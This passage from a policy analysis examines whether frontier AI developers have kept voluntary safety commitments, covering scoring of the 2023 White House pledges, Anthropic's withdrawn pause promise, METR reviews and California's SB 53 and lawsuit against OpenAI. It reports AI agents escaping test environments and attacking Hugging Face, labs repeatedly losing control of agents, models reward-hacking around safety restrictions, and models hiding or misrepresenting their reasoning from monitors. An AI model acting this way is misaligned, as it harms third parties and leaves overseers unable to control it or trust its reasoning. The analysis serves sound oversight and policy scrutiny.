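Some people who usually oppose regulation liked the approach. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has the practical advantage of speed here, since the companies could agree on four layers of checks in a single meeting, while Congress had spent most of the year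 failing to agree on a bill. The companies could also stop following the Accord just as quickly, and the text does not require them to announce it.

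## Have developers kept their voluntary safety promises?

Developers have kept some of their promises and rewritten others. In the most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments, researchers found public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. California's SB 53, which is binding and has a shorter record, has led to one prominent allegation of a violation and no publicly known penalty. The state did sue OpenAI in November, but it cited older laws in the caption of its complaint.

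### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company describes how it secures its weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

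A company earned a point only if its own public documents, available by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta each 67, and Nvidia 50. xAI, which signed the Accord in 2026, did not join the 2023 commitments and has no score.

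| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies make neither and got full marks |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
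| Adversarial testing | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every kind of risk listed |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The paper has two averages for weight security because its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while its table gives Palantir full marks. Weight security is the weakest area by either average.

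The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of the score measures what companies were doing anyway. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it has to do to sell them.

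### What a score based on public documents can miss

A zero means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence. A company might have an excellent program for catching employees who try to steal weights, but score the same as a company with no program because it keeps the program secret so that those employees can't evade it. Secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros, though, since at least one company publicly documented each of the three security measures.

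The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full credit for marking them, which raised the average above the 84 percent scored by the eight companies that do make them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something elsewhere that contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. Nobody checked the companies' statements against what they did internally.

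A high score can be weak evidence of how a company behaves. OpenAI got full marks for adversarial testing, yet in July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The indicators cover whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, but not whether it runs those tests safely.

Every indicator also counts equally, so a company could fail all three indicators for model weight security and still score 90 percent. A government deciding which companies to trust with dangerous models would probably count security more heavily than support for public education.

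An earlier review by MIT Technology Review reached similar conclusions, according to Wang and colleagues. In 2024 its reporter asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Their answers showed progress on adversarial testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and rewarding outside reports of flaws. This review also relied on what companies chose to disclose.

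Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring with evidence from 2026. The closest newer work is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but it measures risk, not whether companies kept their promises. The report covers a pilot assessment of the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents that a company uses internally operate without its knowledge or control. A company could keep every 2023 promise and still do badly on this assessment, because the promises predate the widespread use of such agents. Participation was voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and xAI did not.

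### How company safety policies changed

Anthropic made the strongest promise about stopping. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

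Even that version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same capability level without comparable protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to act.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" training or delay releases when a model's abilities exceeded its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports with outside review. It puts commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the same structure.

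Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The company argued in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

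This argument has some force, because a company that stops also loses its influence over how others build the technology. But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the old exception already covered rivals that went ahead without safeguards. To use that exception, Anthropic would have had to point to what a particular competitor had done. It no longer needs an exception, because the new policy imposes no general duty to pause.

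In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. Withdrawing a promise before it has to be kept is different from breaking it, but people who relied on the promise lose the same protection.

The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with a promise that 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Since each company sets its own thresholds, it can avoid breaking the promise by changing them.

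SB 53 did not prevent any of this. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic rewrote its policy, and it lets developers drop a commitment if they publish the new version and a justification. The legal risk of keeping a demanding commitment probably wasn't Anthropic's main reason for dropping it, because the employee who led the rewrite had started pushing for the change about a year earlier, before California enacted the law.

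OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Its reasoning resembles Anthropic's, but this exception imposes more conditions than a general withdrawal would.

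In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also promised that if a model reached the "Critical" level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking and released it. If the promise still applied, OpenAI needed to have specified those safeguards before the release. They may be the protections described in its safety overview.

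OpenAI's clearest policy change in early 2026 came in February, when it published a narrower interpretation of when its framework requires protections against a model that misbehaves. A watchdog group accused the company of breaking California law that month.

**Google DeepMind.** Google's Frontier Safety Framework was conditional from the start of this period. The February 2025 version recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some protections do little for society unless everyone applies them. If one developer tightly controls a model that can help make a biological weapon, an attacker can use a similar model from a developer that doesn't. In September 2025, Google extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them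 down. By the end of 2025, Google still had made no unconditional promise to pause that it could later withdraw.

By 2026, all three companies had published some reason for considering competitors' behavior when setting their own safeguards. This weakens the case for relying on any one company's restraint. It also supports the companies' argument for a common rule, since each would have less reason to point to the others if all of them had to meet the same standard.

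### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development, whether Anthropic has already observed the speed-up or expects it. The threshold is an early warning, because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to discover new dangers and build safeguards against them.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models from February to July. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which it gave METR. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators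 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave the impression that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR then made its own estimate. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

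The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, so a year's worth of progress would take between about four and eleven months. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Whether a developer has crossed a threshold of two times therefore depends heavily on the method of calculation, which a developer checking its own progress can choose.

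On November 5, METR criticized Anthropic's August conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR had also criticized the previous report, from February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also doubted that employee surveys could measure the speedup reliably.

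Five days after METR's November review, Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This partly avoids METR's criticism that the July models might already have met the threshold.

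Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to pause, because the company had removed its general pause commitment in February. Its remaining duties were mostly to assess and explain the risk through the risk reports, outside review and safety roadmap. Under the 2025 approach, a company that reached a capability level needed specific safeguards and would have had to stop without them.

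METR's reviews are good evidence for voluntary measures in one respect. No federal or state law required Anthropic to give an outside group a private report, internal data and access to its staff, and METR used that access to contradict the company publicly. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern, but they also protect the company's lead.

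It is hard to know why Anthropic changed its public position when it did. METR's review may have persuaded it, or its own forecasts may have risen. Legal risk could also have mattered, since investors can sue more easily over a misleading registration document than over a misleading voluntary safety report.

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed, apparently without outside prompting, that a safeguard against known chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months, and it revised its earlier risk rating, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so for most of a year it believed it was providing protection that it wasn't. A researcher grading its public documents during that time would have given it full marks. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it suggests that even a sincere company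 may not know whether it is keeping its promises.

### What employees told reporters in November

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models far more powerful than the public ones and said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests.

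The sources gave two main technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. This undermines the first layer of the Accord, because a company that promises to monitor its models needs a reliable way to tell what they are doing.

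Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle position was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of the concern, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and pointed to its delay in training a recent model.

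These accounts come from anonymous sources, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills does not say what share of either company's staff agrees with them. But neither company denied having had trouble controlling its models, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that the pace was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

If the sources are right, the abilities of Anthropic's models have outpaced its safeguards, which is roughly the situation its old promise was meant for. Its reply suggests that it might still choose to stop. But executives would now be making that decision without a published rule to follow, while the company answered to new shareholders.

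If companies responded to the danger by keeping more models internal, the public would also know less about the most dangerous ones. O'Melveny explains that California requires developers to publish reports only on models they release, while summaries of the risks from internal models go to a state office.

### The first year of enforcement in California

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The group claimed that this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or conceals its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

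OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model. According to OpenAI, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines a high hacking risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

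Encode's Nathan Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the conclusion about autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for working independently.

The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which enforces whatever plan a company has written. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, designed the tests and judged the results, and only a court could overrule its interpretation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can adopt nearly any plan as long as they follow it and tell the truth about it.

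The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. This doesn't show whether OpenAI complied with the law. The accusation could now lead to a penalty, whereas before 2026 it would have threatened only OpenAI's reputation.

The Hugging Face attack led to much more official activity. In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, the day six companies signed the Accord (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency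 From OpenAI*).

OpenAI meanwhile asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as contrary to the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. The request is consistent with OpenAI's June blueprint, and the company made it while facing questions about an accident that the existing law barely addressed.

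California sued OpenAI on November 16. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but removed safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

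OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have reported similar accidents. Similar accidents elsewhere would not excuse a company's false statement about its own testing, but they make it less likely that OpenAI's accidents resulted only from an unusually careless culture, as the state claims.

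The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant, because the unfair-competition law can cover violations of other statutes. But the older laws suit this case better in some ways. A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. SB 53 also treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only in limited circumstances, such as when someone is hurt. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarizes the charge as deceptive safety claims and models that endanger the public. A company could face that charge even in a state with no frontier safety law.

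The suit could therefore do more to enforce voluntary promises than SB 53 has done so far. If California wins, developers will know they can be held liable for describing their testing as safe when it isn't. They might respond by testing more carefully, saying less, or both.

Legal powers to demand information have limits too. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. An attorney general can demand information that researchers must rely on developers to volunteer, but may still have to go to court to find out what happened.

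### Comparing voluntary and binding rules

A fair comparison would need two groups of similar developers, one bound by law and the other only by its own promises, but no such groups exist. Every leading American developer offers its models in California and has had to follow SB 53 since January 2026. These companies have also made voluntary promises and have had reason to fear federal restrictions like the ones Commerce placed on Anthropic in June.

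Comparing the same companies before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 doesn't show what the law changed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after that date and later gave METR unusually deep access, but other events that year could explain both decisions. Models became much better at hacking, several escaped from tests, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

Wang and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the promises either, because they scored only companies that had made them. To do so, they would have had to know what those companies would have done without signing, or compare them with similar companies that refused to sign.

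Smaller developers, which SB 53 exempts from its heaviest duties, are a poor comparison because they also have fewer staff, less capable models and less public attention. There are also too few frontier developers for even a perfect experiment to be very informative. If a legislature randomly assigned three companies to each of two sets of rules, one serious accident could reverse the result.
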